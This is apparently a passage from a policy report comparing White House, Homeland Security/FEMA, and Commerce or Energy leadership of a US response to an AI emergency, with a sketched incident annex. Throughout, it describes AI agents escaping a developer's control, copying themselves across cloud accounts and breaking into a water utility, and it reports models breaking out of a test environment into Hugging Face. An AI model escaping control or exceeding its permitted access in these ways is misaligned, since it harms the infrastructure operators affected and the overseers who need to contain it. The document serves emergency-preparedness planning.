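The White House list of regular National Security Council members and attendees also leaves out the Secretary of Commerce and the National Cyber Director. The National Security Advisor can invite any senior official, so this is easy to fix if someone remembers that the developer's only contact in Washington works for Commerce.

### Staff, coordinator or standing office

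Advocates of a White House lead disagree about who it should be. The simplest option is to leave the job with the NSC staff, under the National Security Advisor or a deputy, which requires no new post. This would work better with some preparation. For example, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, recommends an AI working group under the NSC and the White House science office. Horizon describes the NSC as a former hub for emerging-technology policy that cut across departments. But Trump's officials mostly bypassed it in their response to Mythos, so a President who chose this option would have to restore the practice of coordinating through the NSC.

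A second possibility is a named coordinator, and the precedent people usually cite is the 2014 Ebola response. On 30 September 2014 doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had travelled from Liberia. Two nurses who treated him caught it, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, was heavily criticized. On 17 October President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, as Ebola response coordinator. Critics thought Klain's lack of medical training disqualified him, but the White House replied that it already had doctors and needed a manager.

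Klain reported to the National Security Advisor, Susan Rice, and the Homeland Security Advisor, Lisa Monaco. The post let him call departments together, follow up on their promises and take disputes to people who saw the President daily. He worked on the emergency budget request, for which Congress approved about $5.4 billion that December, and on preparing hospitals to take patients. He ran none of the operations. The CDC kept advising hospitals, the aid agency USAID led the relief effort abroad, and the soldiers in Liberia stayed under military command.

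The post's limits showed in its first week. The governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for returning medical workers that went further than federal health officials advised, and New Jersey kept a nurse in an isolation tent over a weekend. Klain had no power to stop them. A few days later the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, approved 21 days of supervised isolation for troops coming home from West Africa, which was stricter than the CDC wanted for civilians. So even within the federal government, a coordinator with the President's backing did not produce the same policy across agencies.

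It is hard to judge how much credit Klain deserves. Doctors in the United States diagnosed only one more case after he started work, and that was the next day, so US cases would probably have stopped without him. His appointment came seventeen days after the Dallas diagnosis and ten weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. Ebola spreads slowly enough to allow such a delay, but AI agents that can copy themselves between cloud accounts move too fast for it. A coordinator for an AI emergency would need to be in place at the White House beforehand, with a staff and a list of phone numbers.

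Obama's White House tried to keep the capacity by creating an NSC directorate for global health security in 2016. Trump's first administration disbanded it in 2018 and Biden restored it in 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States National Security Council*. A new president can close a unit that exists only by presidential choice.

Congress can prevent that by creating a standing office in law, as it did in 2021 with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The director needs Senate confirmation and is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity. The statute also makes the director responsible for coordinating plans for the response to major cyberattacks, which is closer to a crisis role than anything the 1947 Act gives the NSC staff. But the director may not direct criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence activities. A National AI Director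 on the same pattern would have an office established by law and a mandate to convene agencies, but would still have to persuade the FBI to cooperate.

The cyber office's record this year does little to recommend the model. Sean Cairncross, the director, helped lead the response to Mythos and carried out the June executive order, but he clashed with colleagues and industry over how closely to oversee the leading models. He lost the job in November, during the outages. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, but she cannot serve as acting director while she waits for the Senate, so Clayton is filling in. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a former senior cyber official who says constant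 turnover has left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". The office has also shrunk since Trump returned to power.

On 25 November the White House announced that it would put its cyber policy and operations teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, with the stated aim of "effective integration" (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). The cyber director's office will become part of the new structure, though the announcement gave no completion date (EdexLive, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*). Congress's statute has kept the office in existence but could not keep it influential. The confirmation requirement gives a director standing, but it also left the post without a permanent holder during a crisis.

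### Few people, many posts

The Trump administration cut the NSC staff in May 2025, sending more than a hundred people home in a single day. News reports differed widely on how many would remain. More changes followed in June 2026, when the NSC's senior Europe official was about to leave. Some sources expected Rubio to gain tighter control of daily policymaking, according to Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026).

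Rubio has been both Secretary of State and National Security Advisor since that May. *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reports that he received his formal commission as National Security Advisor only in September 2026. He still held both posts in late November. He has denied reports that he might leave, and HuffPost's *Ρούμπιο*, in Greek, reports that he told the New York Times he means to stay at the State Department until January 2029. If he had left, two of the most important posts in an emergency could have become vacant at once.

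Clayton is now acting cyber director and also runs national intelligence and the Super Intelligence Force, so he and Rubio hold five of the posts from which a White House lead might come. On the Saturday of the hypothetical case, Rubio would need to call the foreign government whose territory holds some of the servers, and would also chair the meeting where the State Department argued its side.

Supporters can reasonably reply that Henry Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser from 1973 to 1975, and that combining the posts at least ends the old feud between the State Department and the NSC staff. They can also argue that an office that convenes agencies doesn't need hundreds of people. Congress thought the staff was too large in 2016, when it capped policy positions at 200, and the White House says its cyber teams are now "rapidly staffing up". In an AI emergency,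 the size of the staff matters less than whether anyone on it can understand an engineer's explanation of what a model is doing, and hurried cuts tend to lose such people. The staff can borrow them from CAISI or the NSA, but only if someone has arranged it before the emergency.

The President's attention is a harder limit. A President can follow only a few things closely at once, and finding every copy of a runaway model could take months. Presidents usually delegate in such cases. Klain's appointment let Rice and Monaco carry on with the campaign against Islamic State that autumn. The delegate has to be able to go back to the President when two cabinet members refuse to give way, and that depends more on the delegate's personal standing than on the wording of the appointment.

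White House staff may also disagree among themselves, and they can settle disputes between departments only while they agree on who speaks for the President. Horizon reports that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version of the June order, and it describes power in the White House as informal and quick to shift. Stephen Miller has since replaced Susie Wiles, who pushed for the voluntary approach after Mythos, as chief of staff, and one of his first tasks was replacing Cairncross.

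Congress would see less of a response led by the White House than of one led by a department. The National Security Advisor needs no Senate confirmation, and Presidents have usually refused to let their advisors testify. When a House committee invited Klain in his first week, the White House declined for him. The public would also have less access, because a federal appeals court held in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) that the NSC is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Rubio does appear before committees as Secretary of State, but that does not oblige him to discuss his advice to the President. These limits will matter more in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

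Supporters of White House leadership can reply that the departments doing the work would still answer to Congress. A committee could summon the FBI director or the head of CISA and learn what their agencies did, though perhaps not why the White House told them to act or wait. That gap may be tolerable in an emergency lasting a few days if a good record survives. NSPM-1 requires the NSC's executive secretary to record what the principals decided and what they left undecided.

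### The Iran-Contra warning

The oldest objection is that the NSC advises and has no line authority, the power to give orders down a chain of command. In the mid-1980s, some of President Reagan's NSC staff acted as if they had it. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North and others arranged secret arms sales to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, whom Congress had barred the government from arming. Reagan appointed a review board led by former senator John Tower, with Edmund Muskie and Brent Scowcroft. The Tower Commission reported in February 1987 that the staff had taken over operations that belonged to the departments, and that people who run an operation can no longer review it with detachment. It recommended that the NSC staff not carry out policy.

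Opponents of a White House lead often cite only the Tower Commission's objection to National Security Council staff running operations. The commission was content for the staff to convene agencies. It also wanted the National Security Advisor to chair the senior interagency committees, and it saw no need to rewrite the 1947 Act. A supporter of the White House can accept the whole report and argue that the President's staff should coordinate while others run operations. Klain's post worked that way, and so did the role Bush gave his assistants in 2003.

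In an emergency, White House staff would find it hard to coordinate the response without also directing operations. An aide on the phone with a cloud company's security chief will be tempted to ask for servers to be shut down, and the company may not feel free to refuse. Robert Gates, defence secretary under Bush and Obama, complained in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that NSC staff telephoned military commanders directly. He was describing ordinary wartime business, with a full chain of command in place. An AI emergency would have no such chain unless another body was already running operations on the ground.

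Even if the White House led the response, it would need an agency that can send people into the field. The NSC staff cannot go to a water utility and help its engineers isolate a pump controller. FEMA and CISA, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, exist to send people to places like that.

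## The case for Homeland Security and an AI annex to the National Response Framework

The Secretary of Homeland Security is already the default coordinator of domestic incidents, and two of the department's agencies would carry out most of the response. FEMA brings federal agencies together in a disaster, and CISA helps the owners of computer systems and infrastructure deal with attacks. Supporters of a Homeland Security lead would add an AI incident annex, agreed beforehand, that specifies which agency leads in each kind of AI emergency and which agencies support it. The annex could let other agencies lead in some emergencies. The closest existing model, the annex for nuclear emergencies, already does this.

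### How the framework and its annexes work

The National Response Framework describes how federal agencies, states, local governments and companies should work together in emergencies of every kind. FEMA published the fourth edition in October 2019, drawing on the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. The framework is always in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service, so officials can use it without declaring an emergency. FEMA's *National Response Framework* (2019) also allows them to use parts of it "in anticipation of a significant event". That would suit an AI emergency, in which a response may help most before anyone is hurt.

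Much of the federal help goes through fifteen Emergency Support Functions, which group the kinds of support that agencies provide. One agency coordinates each function. The health department coordinates public health, the EPA handles oil and hazardous materials, and FEMA does information and planning. CISA coordinates the fourteenth, which FEMA introduced in 2019 to connect the government with businesses and infrastructure operators. FEMA can activate the functions without a presidential disaster declaration, but the agency leading the response then has to reimburse FEMA, and FEMA may limit its help to protect its work on declared disasters. None of the fifteen is for AI. In the invented case, responders would quickly find someone through these functions who understands the water utility's pumps, but nobody who understands the model.

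An incident annex adds detail for one kind of emergency. Nuclear incidents, biological incidents and long power outages each have one. Annexes used to attach directly to the framework. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress also required agencies to write operational plans, and FEMA now attaches the annexes to the main one, the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan. An "AI annex to the National Response Framework" would strictly be an annex to that plan, though people still use the older name.

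President Trump's March 2025 order on state and local preparedness could change all of this. It gave the National Security Advisor 240 days to review national preparedness and response policy and recommend moving away from an "all-hazards" approach, and it gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes to the government's overlapping lists of "functions", including the Emergency Support Functions. Both deadlines have passed, but in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2019 edition of the framework as the latest available to the public.

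FEMA's future is less settled than the framework's. Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form, and bills in Congress range from making it an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it. The FEMA Review Council, which he set up to recommend reforms, reported in May 2026. Its first recommendation, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), is that states and localities lead disaster response with federal support. That may be sensible for floods, but no state is well placed to lead the response to an AI model running on servers in several places at once.

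### The nuclear and biological annexes

A nuclear emergency can start at a company's plant, with a federal weapon or with a terrorist, and it can be an accident or an attack. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) therefore assigns the lead according to the source. Generally, the agency that owns, authorizes or regulates the facility or activity leads, if it has authority to manage federal actions on the site.

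The defence and energy departments therefore lead the response to incidents involving their own facilities, materials and weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leads for the civilian nuclear plants and materials it licenses, and NASA leads if one of its spacecraft comes down with radioactive material on board. The EPA leads at facilities with no federal owner or licence, and at those whose owners cannot pay or respond. If the incident is deliberate, Homeland Security leads through FEMA, regardless of who owned the material.

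On the first day, nobody may know whether an incident was deliberate. US policy is to treat any possible terrorist incident as actual terrorism until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI, determines otherwise. Investigators therefore join the response from the beginning and can withdraw if the incident turns out to have been an accident.

The annex also allows several agencies to lead at once. If a licensed reactor releases radiation beyond its fence, the NRC remains the main federal authority on the site, while FEMA may take over coordinating the federal response outside it. The Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team provides scientists and monitoring equipment in all types of incident. The team is small, and the department expects that after a few days to a week of intense work, the team would struggle to continue without substantial help from similar specialists elsewhere.

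FEMA's rules for passing on a warning would be worth copying even if the rest of the annex were rejected. A plant's operator is usually the first to know of an incident, and the law requires companies with an NRC licence to tell the NRC and the state and local governments. Any government body that hears of an incident notifies the agency listed as lead, which then tells Homeland Security's operations centre and, if a crime is suspected, the nearest FBI office. If a state asks the wrong federal agency for help, that agency must notify the right one, so a county official doesn't need to know the list of lead agencies.

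The nuclear annex gives no agency new legal power, and its simplest rule for choosing a lead agency works poorly for AI. The NRC leads the response at a civilian reactor because it has licensed the reactor and inspected it for years. Frontier models are the most likely source of an AI emergency, but no federal agency licenses them, and CAISI's agreements with their developers are voluntary. The nuclear rule would therefore not identify a lead agency for an emergency involving one of these models.

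The line between accident and attack is also less clear for AI. Suppose a company gives an agent an ordinary task, and the agent breaks into a water utility while carrying it out. Nobody intended the break-in, but the utility's staff would see the same traces a hostile hacker leaves. If the annex gave Homeland Security every deliberate incident, it would need to specify whether cases like this count as deliberate. Otherwise, officials would begin the emergency by arguing over the annex.

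The *Biological Incident Annex* that accompanied the 2008 framework named the Department of Health and Human Services the primary agency for the public-health and medical response, whether the disease was natural or spread by terrorists. One department can hold that role because most of the work is the same in both cases. Doctors have to diagnose the disease, treat patients and trace contacts before anyone knows where it came from, and the FBI can investigate alongside them.

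AI emergencies have no such common core. AI agents loose on cloud accounts, a stolen model and a pathogen made with a chatbot's help would need different responses, so the nuclear pattern suits AI better. The biological pattern is easier to remember in a crisis, though, and an AI annex could borrow from it by naming one body to take the first report, whatever the event turned out to be.

### Why supporters want an annex

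Supporters can point to the government's preparations for the Year 2000 computer problem as a precedent. In the late 1990s officials feared that software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. FEMA prepared a supplement to the Federal Response Plan, the framework's predecessor, and chaired a working group on the emergency services, while the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion coordinated the wider effort. The comparison has limits, because everyone knew the date in advance and the bug could not spread between machines. But it does show that FEMA can plan for a failure of technology before it happens, without a new department or statute.

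FEMA also has experience helping when there is no disaster declaration, as in the invented case. It deployed to eleven such incidents in 2022 and 2023. When a train carrying vinyl chloride and other hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the EPA handled the contamination, and President Biden ultimately denied the state's request for a major disaster declaration. FEMA still sent a senior official and an incident team, coordinated with the governor's office and helped check on families door to door. Its staff did not have to understand vinyl chloride to be useful, and supporters think the same would be true of AI.

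Other candidates to lead the response would find it harder to match Homeland Security's links outside Washington. State emergency managers already work regularly with FEMA's regional offices, and CISA has advisers around the country who visit water systems and power companies. The department could also speak to the public immediately and in plain terms.

Homeland Security would have to write the annex so that it could be shared with companies. FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) has handling instructions that limit it to people with a need to know, although the document is on FEMA's website. If an AI annex were actually restricted that way, it would not reach the cloud companies and utilities whose help it depended on.

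The department also runs emergency exercises. FEMA (2026) reported that before the 2026 World Cup, its training university ran courses for four host areas in which local officials and emergency managers practised coordinating and making decisions in simulated incidents. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. CISA's exercises dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, so the department would still need to run one on loss of control.

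### Who has proposed a national AI emergency plan

None of the American proposals described so far is for an annex. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed a new preparedness office, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident doctrine, mostly for attacks on agencies' own systems. Congress came closer with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which doesn't single out AI but requires Homeland Security to add an annex on catastrophic incidents to the federal operational plans, with a strategy for keeping the population safe and supplied. RAND's assessment of global risks under the same act, published in 2024, covers AI as one of six hazards. Such an annex would help people live through a catastrophe, whatever its cause, but it would not establish who tries to stop a model that has escaped.

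China has gone further on paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

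The guidelines are addressed to companies that provide AI services, so they do not settle which ministry would be in command. Zhang and colleagues also judge China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk before an emergency to be underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators make frontier developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous capability, and they compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An American annex would mainly organize the response after an emergency began, so their paper supports government preparation for AI emergencies more than it supports an annex.

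The argument closest to the American one comes from Australia, where the government decided to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. In response, *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published in Open Forum by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, calls for a separate AI category in that framework and a dedicated plan. Without one, Grundy and Sadler expect officials to fall back on the cyber plan, which is for events that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon damages none of these, and its developer may not have suffered a breach. Grundy and Sadler argue that treating the event as a cyber incident would bring in the wrong people with "the wrong playbook".

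Supporters of an AI annex want the plan to settle some decisions before a crisis, such as who can authorize restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a data centre to act. Their argument is probably right for biological misuse. It is weaker for the hypothetical case in which agents have entered a utility's computers, because the utility would want a cyber team.

### A sketch of an AI annex

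The annex below is a sketch, invented to show what such a document would have to decide.

The sketched AI annex covers every kind of AI emergency except the military use of AI in armed conflict, much as FEMA's nuclear annex excludes nuclear war.

The annex's trigger is the hardest part to write, because a lead agency that waits for proof of harm would usually start too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point with eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. Any of three conditions qualifies immediately, even if no one has confirmed harm. These are that a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that a model's weights are stolen or leaked, or that a developer loses control of its model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues took the idea from the World Health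 Organization, which requires countries to report a single case of smallpox. They think it is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results.

The sketch uses these three conditions as its trigger inside the United States. In the invented case, the developer's discovery on Saturday morning would be enough, because the agents are running on accounts the company does not control. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues read California's frontier AI law as making the theft of a model's weights reportable only after it has led to death, injury or property damage.

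The sketch also has a lower level, an alert, which brings agencies onto a call without activating the annex. It would cover near misses and clusters of small incidents that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and found that five needed international coordination, two warranted alerts and three needed no international response. An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, was among the last three. That may be reasonable when the question is whether countries should coordinate, but an American annex should not ignore such a case, so its alert level would have to be easier to reach. Gomez and colleagues were also testing their own criteria on paper, and nobody has used them in a live emergency.

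The lead then depends on the type of event, as it does for nuclear incidents.

| Type of event | Lead in the sketch | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| A federal department loses control of a model on its own systems | That department | The owner leads at defence and energy sites |
| A private developer loses control, by accident or for unknown reasons | Homeland Security coordinates; CAISI leads on the model itself | The NRC leads on the site; FEMA may coordinate beyond it |
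| Someone uses a model in a deliberate attack inside the United States | Homeland Security; the FBI investigates | FEMA leads in all deliberate nuclear incidents |
| Someone steals a model's weights, with no other harm yet | The FBI, with the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | The FBI until people are exposed, then the health department | The health department's role in the 2008 biological annex |
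| A model causes harm only in other countries | The State Department | State leads US help to foreign governments after nuclear incidents |

The second row is the most open to dispute. The NRC can lead at a reactor because it has power over the operator, but CAISI has no such power over a developer. The Energy Department's laboratories might be a better choice, and a reader who trusts neither could give both halves to Homeland Security and have the others advise it.

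Other agencies would support the lead as they do now. The NSA could look for signs of foreign involvement, the EPA would help with drinking water, and Treasury would work with the banks if the agents reached them. CISA would use Emergency Support Function 14 to contact utilities and cloud providers.

Companies would need one telephone number that CISA staff answer day and night. FEMA's forwarding rule would apply, so a developer who called CAISI out of habit would still reach the lead. The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force would have to pass reports to the same desk within minutes. In return, each developer and large cloud provider would name someone on call who can close accounts and someone who can approve the release of logs. An annex can ask companies for this but cannot require it, just as FEMA's nuclear annex cannot create a duty to report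 that is not already in law.

The annex also needs a way to end. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four stages of reversing the damage: containing the incident, restoring control, repairing the technical systems, and undoing the wider effects on society. Under the sketch, the lead would stand down after the first two stages and leave the repairs to the usual agencies and owners. But nobody can ever be sure that stolen weights are contained, so the annex would lapse after thirty days unless the Secretary of Homeland Security renewed it in writing. The FBI would keep tracing the thieves under its ordinary powers.

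### Would the annex work?

Annexes go out of date. FEMA took seven years to replace the 2016 nuclear annex and six to replace the 2017 biological annex. The 2008 *National Response Framework* left its predecessor's incident annexes in force "until superseded at a later date". An AI annex from December 2024 would have directed developers to the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI six months later. It would have included no role for Treasury and no mention of the Super Intelligence Force.

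FEMA can move faster. It corrected two passages of the nuclear annex within weeks of publishing it in 2023, and in February 2025 it issued the *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025), less than two years after the annex it extends. An AI annex could keep phone numbers, triggers and office names in an appendix that one official may change, and leave the division of roles in the main text. This would fix most of the problem, but someone would still have to reopen the whole document when the President reassigns the roles, as Trump did twice in 2026.

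Responders may also fail to use an up-to-date plan. In October 2001, one of several mailed letters containing anthrax reached Senator Tom Daschle's office. The Federal Response Plan already had a terrorism annex, which made the Justice Department responsible for handling an attack and FEMA responsible for handling its effects. According to a 2002 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service, responders on Capitol Hill did not consciously follow the plan and were mostly unaware that it could help them. The Capitol Police Board hired an outside consultant to take command. The case suggests that publishing an annex is not enough and that officials should also rehearse it, so that they know about it before an emergency.

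Lack of staff is a more serious problem. FEMA began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 percent of its incident-management workforce available, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. FEMA had 710 emergency and disaster declarations still open, up from 495 three years earlier. The 12 percent counts only people who were free to deploy, so it reflects FEMA's workload as well as its staff losses. But experienced leaders had left, and Homeland Security had lent some FEMA staff to help recruit immigration officers. CISA shrank from roughly 3,400 people at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later. Neither agency has ever employed many people who could judge what a frontier model was doing.

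Both agencies have started to rebuild. More than 270 members of FEMA's incident teams took part in readiness work over several months before the 2026 hurricane season, according to FEMA (2026), and the White House announced a hiring push at CISA in November. Supporters add that FEMA does not employ the nuclear experts either, since the Department of Energy provides them. This is a good answer to concerns about expertise, but it does little to address staffing. FEMA can cut back its help in an undeclared emergency if declared disasters need its people, which could happen if an AI emergency came during hurricane season.

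The strongest objection to this case is that the framework was designed for events that have already happened, in which the federal government helps a state rescue people and rebuild. FEMA's nuclear annex does include stopping and containing harmful effects, but it expects most of the coordinated response to begin within 72 hours, and within 24 to 48 hours where possible. By then, AI agents that can open new cloud accounts could have moved many times.

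The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is an example of this mismatch. The federal government directs the response to a large oil spill under a separate national plan, whereas under the framework the response builds up from local governments. Admiral Thad Allen, who commanded the spill response, warned afterwards that trying to reconcile the two plans during a major disaster "is not a good business practice". An AI emergency would resemble the oil spill more than a hurricane, because the first task would be to shut off a source that a company controls.

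Supporters can reply by dividing the work as the nuclear annex does at a reactor. A technical agency would lead on the model, working with the developer and the cloud companies to find the copies and shut them down, while Homeland Security dealt with the water utility, the states and the public. The annex would still be worth having, because no other department is as well prepared to handle the consequences. But Homeland Security would then lead the part of the response that begins after the agents have got into a system. The decision whether to cut them off would depend on people who can read the developer's logs, and the agencies that can best claim to have such people are in the Commerce and Energy departments.

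## The case for Commerce or Energy, the departments with technical staff

In the invented case, CISA and the FBI disagree about whether to cut the AI agents off. The right choice depends on what the agents would do if somebody closed their known cloud accounts. If they would move to accounts nobody has found yet, it might be better to watch them for a few hours while the water utility runs its pumps by hand. The case for a Commerce or Energy lead is, more generally, that every other decision depends on judging what a model is doing and how dangerous it is, so whoever can make that judgement should lead.

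Supporters add that a lead without technical staff would depend on the developer's account of its own model, and the developer may be at fault. The lead could ask CAISI or a national laboratory for a second opinion, but would then have to choose quickly between two expert answers without understanding the subject.

The argument assumes that government specialists could reach a judgement quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS describes as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment. The models got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests models, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR was explaining an attack that was already over, so a team trying to stop one might work faster and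 accept a less complete explanation. Even so, a rough answer is the most to expect in the first hours, and it may be wrong. METR's investigators also came from outside both departments.

### Commerce and its testing centre

Commerce's claim rests on NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until Trump's September order. According to its web page, CAISSI is still industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for backdoors and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on testing methods.

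None of these tasks concerns emergencies. Supporters think taking on emergencies would be a small step, because a developer's staff already know whom to call and CAISI's testers may already have worked on the model that has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work in September 2025. According to CNAS's summary, CAISI and its British counterpart helped both companies find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, and Anthropic said the two institutes had helped it strengthen its monitoring and response procedures. These accounts are probably generous, since the companies favoured the partnership, but people who have already broken a company's safeguards have a head start when those safeguards fail. CAISI has also signed testing agreements with other developers, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind,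 Microsoft, and xAI*.

CAISI can test a model without anyone's permission once the developer has published its weights. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and has since assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. In the 2024 biological scenario, CAISI could download the same model and start work that morning.

CAISI also chairs a group of agencies that would need one another's help in an emergency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. Its founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They jointly develop tests, assess national-security risks, and run red-teaming exercises,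 in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

TRAINS is the nearest thing the government has to a standing panel of AI specialists from several departments, and it gives Commerce some practice in convening them, but only for research. An emergency lead would have to ask those specialists to drop their other work at short notice, and then settle disputes between their bosses. The founding members also did not include the FBI or the State Department, which would both have a part in the invented case.

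### Guidance for AI incidents

The AI Action Plan asked NIST to bring AI into incident response, and NIST has started. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by staff at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI for a workshop in May, proposed two categories of incident. In "AI cybersecurity incidents", someone compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a model or tampering with its training data. In "AI-induced incidents", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, for example when a criminal gets a model's help with a bioweapon or a model fails while running critical infrastructure.

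NIST and CAISI plan two workstreams. One will update existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

On the Saturday in the invented case, nobody would know which guidance to use, because the event falls under the cybersecurity workstream if an outsider stole the model and under the other workstream if the agents got out by themselves. The working definition of an AI-induced incident also requires that harm has occurred, so the agents would not have met it while they were sitting in cloud accounts the company did not control. By the time they had entered the utility's computers, the best moment to act would have passed. Raunak and Cihon presented these as working definitions and invited the workshop to look for flaws, so NIST could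 still fix both problems. Even then, the guidance will be useful mainly as a manual for response teams, because neither workstream is meant to settle which agency directs the others.

### What CNAS recommended

CNAS's November 2025 report, by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers, is the proposal people are most likely to cite for a Commerce lead, because it recommends making CAISI "the federal government's interagency lead for AI risks". The report argues that every agency's AI work needs deep technical expertise, which is scarce enough to be worth concentrating in one place. It also says that only the government has the classified data and weapons knowledge to test models for the gravest dangers. Testing American models before release gives early warning of capabilities that cheaper and foreign models tend to reach soon afterwards. Finally, CAISI already had working relationships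 with the developers, which a voluntary system depends on.

CNAS put this recommendation under "situational awareness", its term for noticing and understanding new capabilities. It assigned incident response quite differently.

| What CNAS recommended | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Serve as interagency lead for AI risks | CAISI, complementing other agencies' expertise |
| Run a standing AI National Security working group | The White House science office and the NSC, jointly |
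| Update the incident-response playbooks | CISA and other agencies, with AI companies and experts |
| Share threat information across critical infrastructure | A centre set up by Homeland Security, with the AI industry represented |
| Hold regular tabletop exercises | CISA, advised by CAISI and leading AI companies |
| Review incidents afterwards | A new AI Security Review Board with power to subpoena companies |
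| Agree best practice for live incidents with other countries, including adversaries | The US government; no agency named |

CNAS's reason for proposing a White House working group weighs against Commerce leading in an emergency. CNAS argued that no single agency can manage the full range of AI risks, and that national-security failures often come from agencies not sharing what they know, as before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It therefore proposed that CAISI explain the danger, the White House bring the departments together, and CISA rehearse the response. Supporters of Commerce can cite CNAS's reasons for trusting CAISI's judgement, but CNAS did not propose that CAISI manage a crisis.

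### Energy and the weapons laboratories

The Energy Department has the equipment that CAISI lacks. It operates three of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), and its Office of Science funds AI research that includes classified projects. Horizon reports that the department's laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

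On the Saturday, if the developer handed over a copy of the escaped model, a laboratory could run it on an isolated machine, close its simulated accounts one by one and see whether its agents gave up or looked for new accounts. The laboratory could also use intelligence in the test that no company is allowed to see. CAISI would find this harder, since even the much larger CAISI that CNAS proposed would have only $5 million a year for computing. But the experiment would take time to set up, and the copy might behave differently from agents that had been loose for a day.

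Energy's other asset is its knowledge of weapons. Most of the people who can judge whether a chatbot's instructions would produce a working nuclear device are at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Besides the NNSA's testing for nuclear risks, the 2024 memorandum told the department to coordinate the government's assessments of chemical, biological and other threats, according to DOE (2024). Energy has also done practical work with an AI developer, though on one narrow subject. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had built a classifier with the NNSA to tell dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that the classifier was right about 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

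Energy's Nuclear Emergency Support Team is also a working model for providing technical help quickly. The government created it after an extortionist claimed in 1974 to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The threat was a hoax, but it showed that scientists had no organised way to search a city. Most team members now have ordinary jobs at the laboratories and train together for emergencies.

A police officer who gets an odd reading from a radiation detector can send it to on-call scientists, who often identify the source remotely as something harmless, such as medical material. If they cannot, a regional team brings better instruments to the scene, and weapons specialists follow if the evidence calls for them. When the incident may be a crime, the FBI is in charge throughout, and the scientists advise it on what the object is and how to make it safe.

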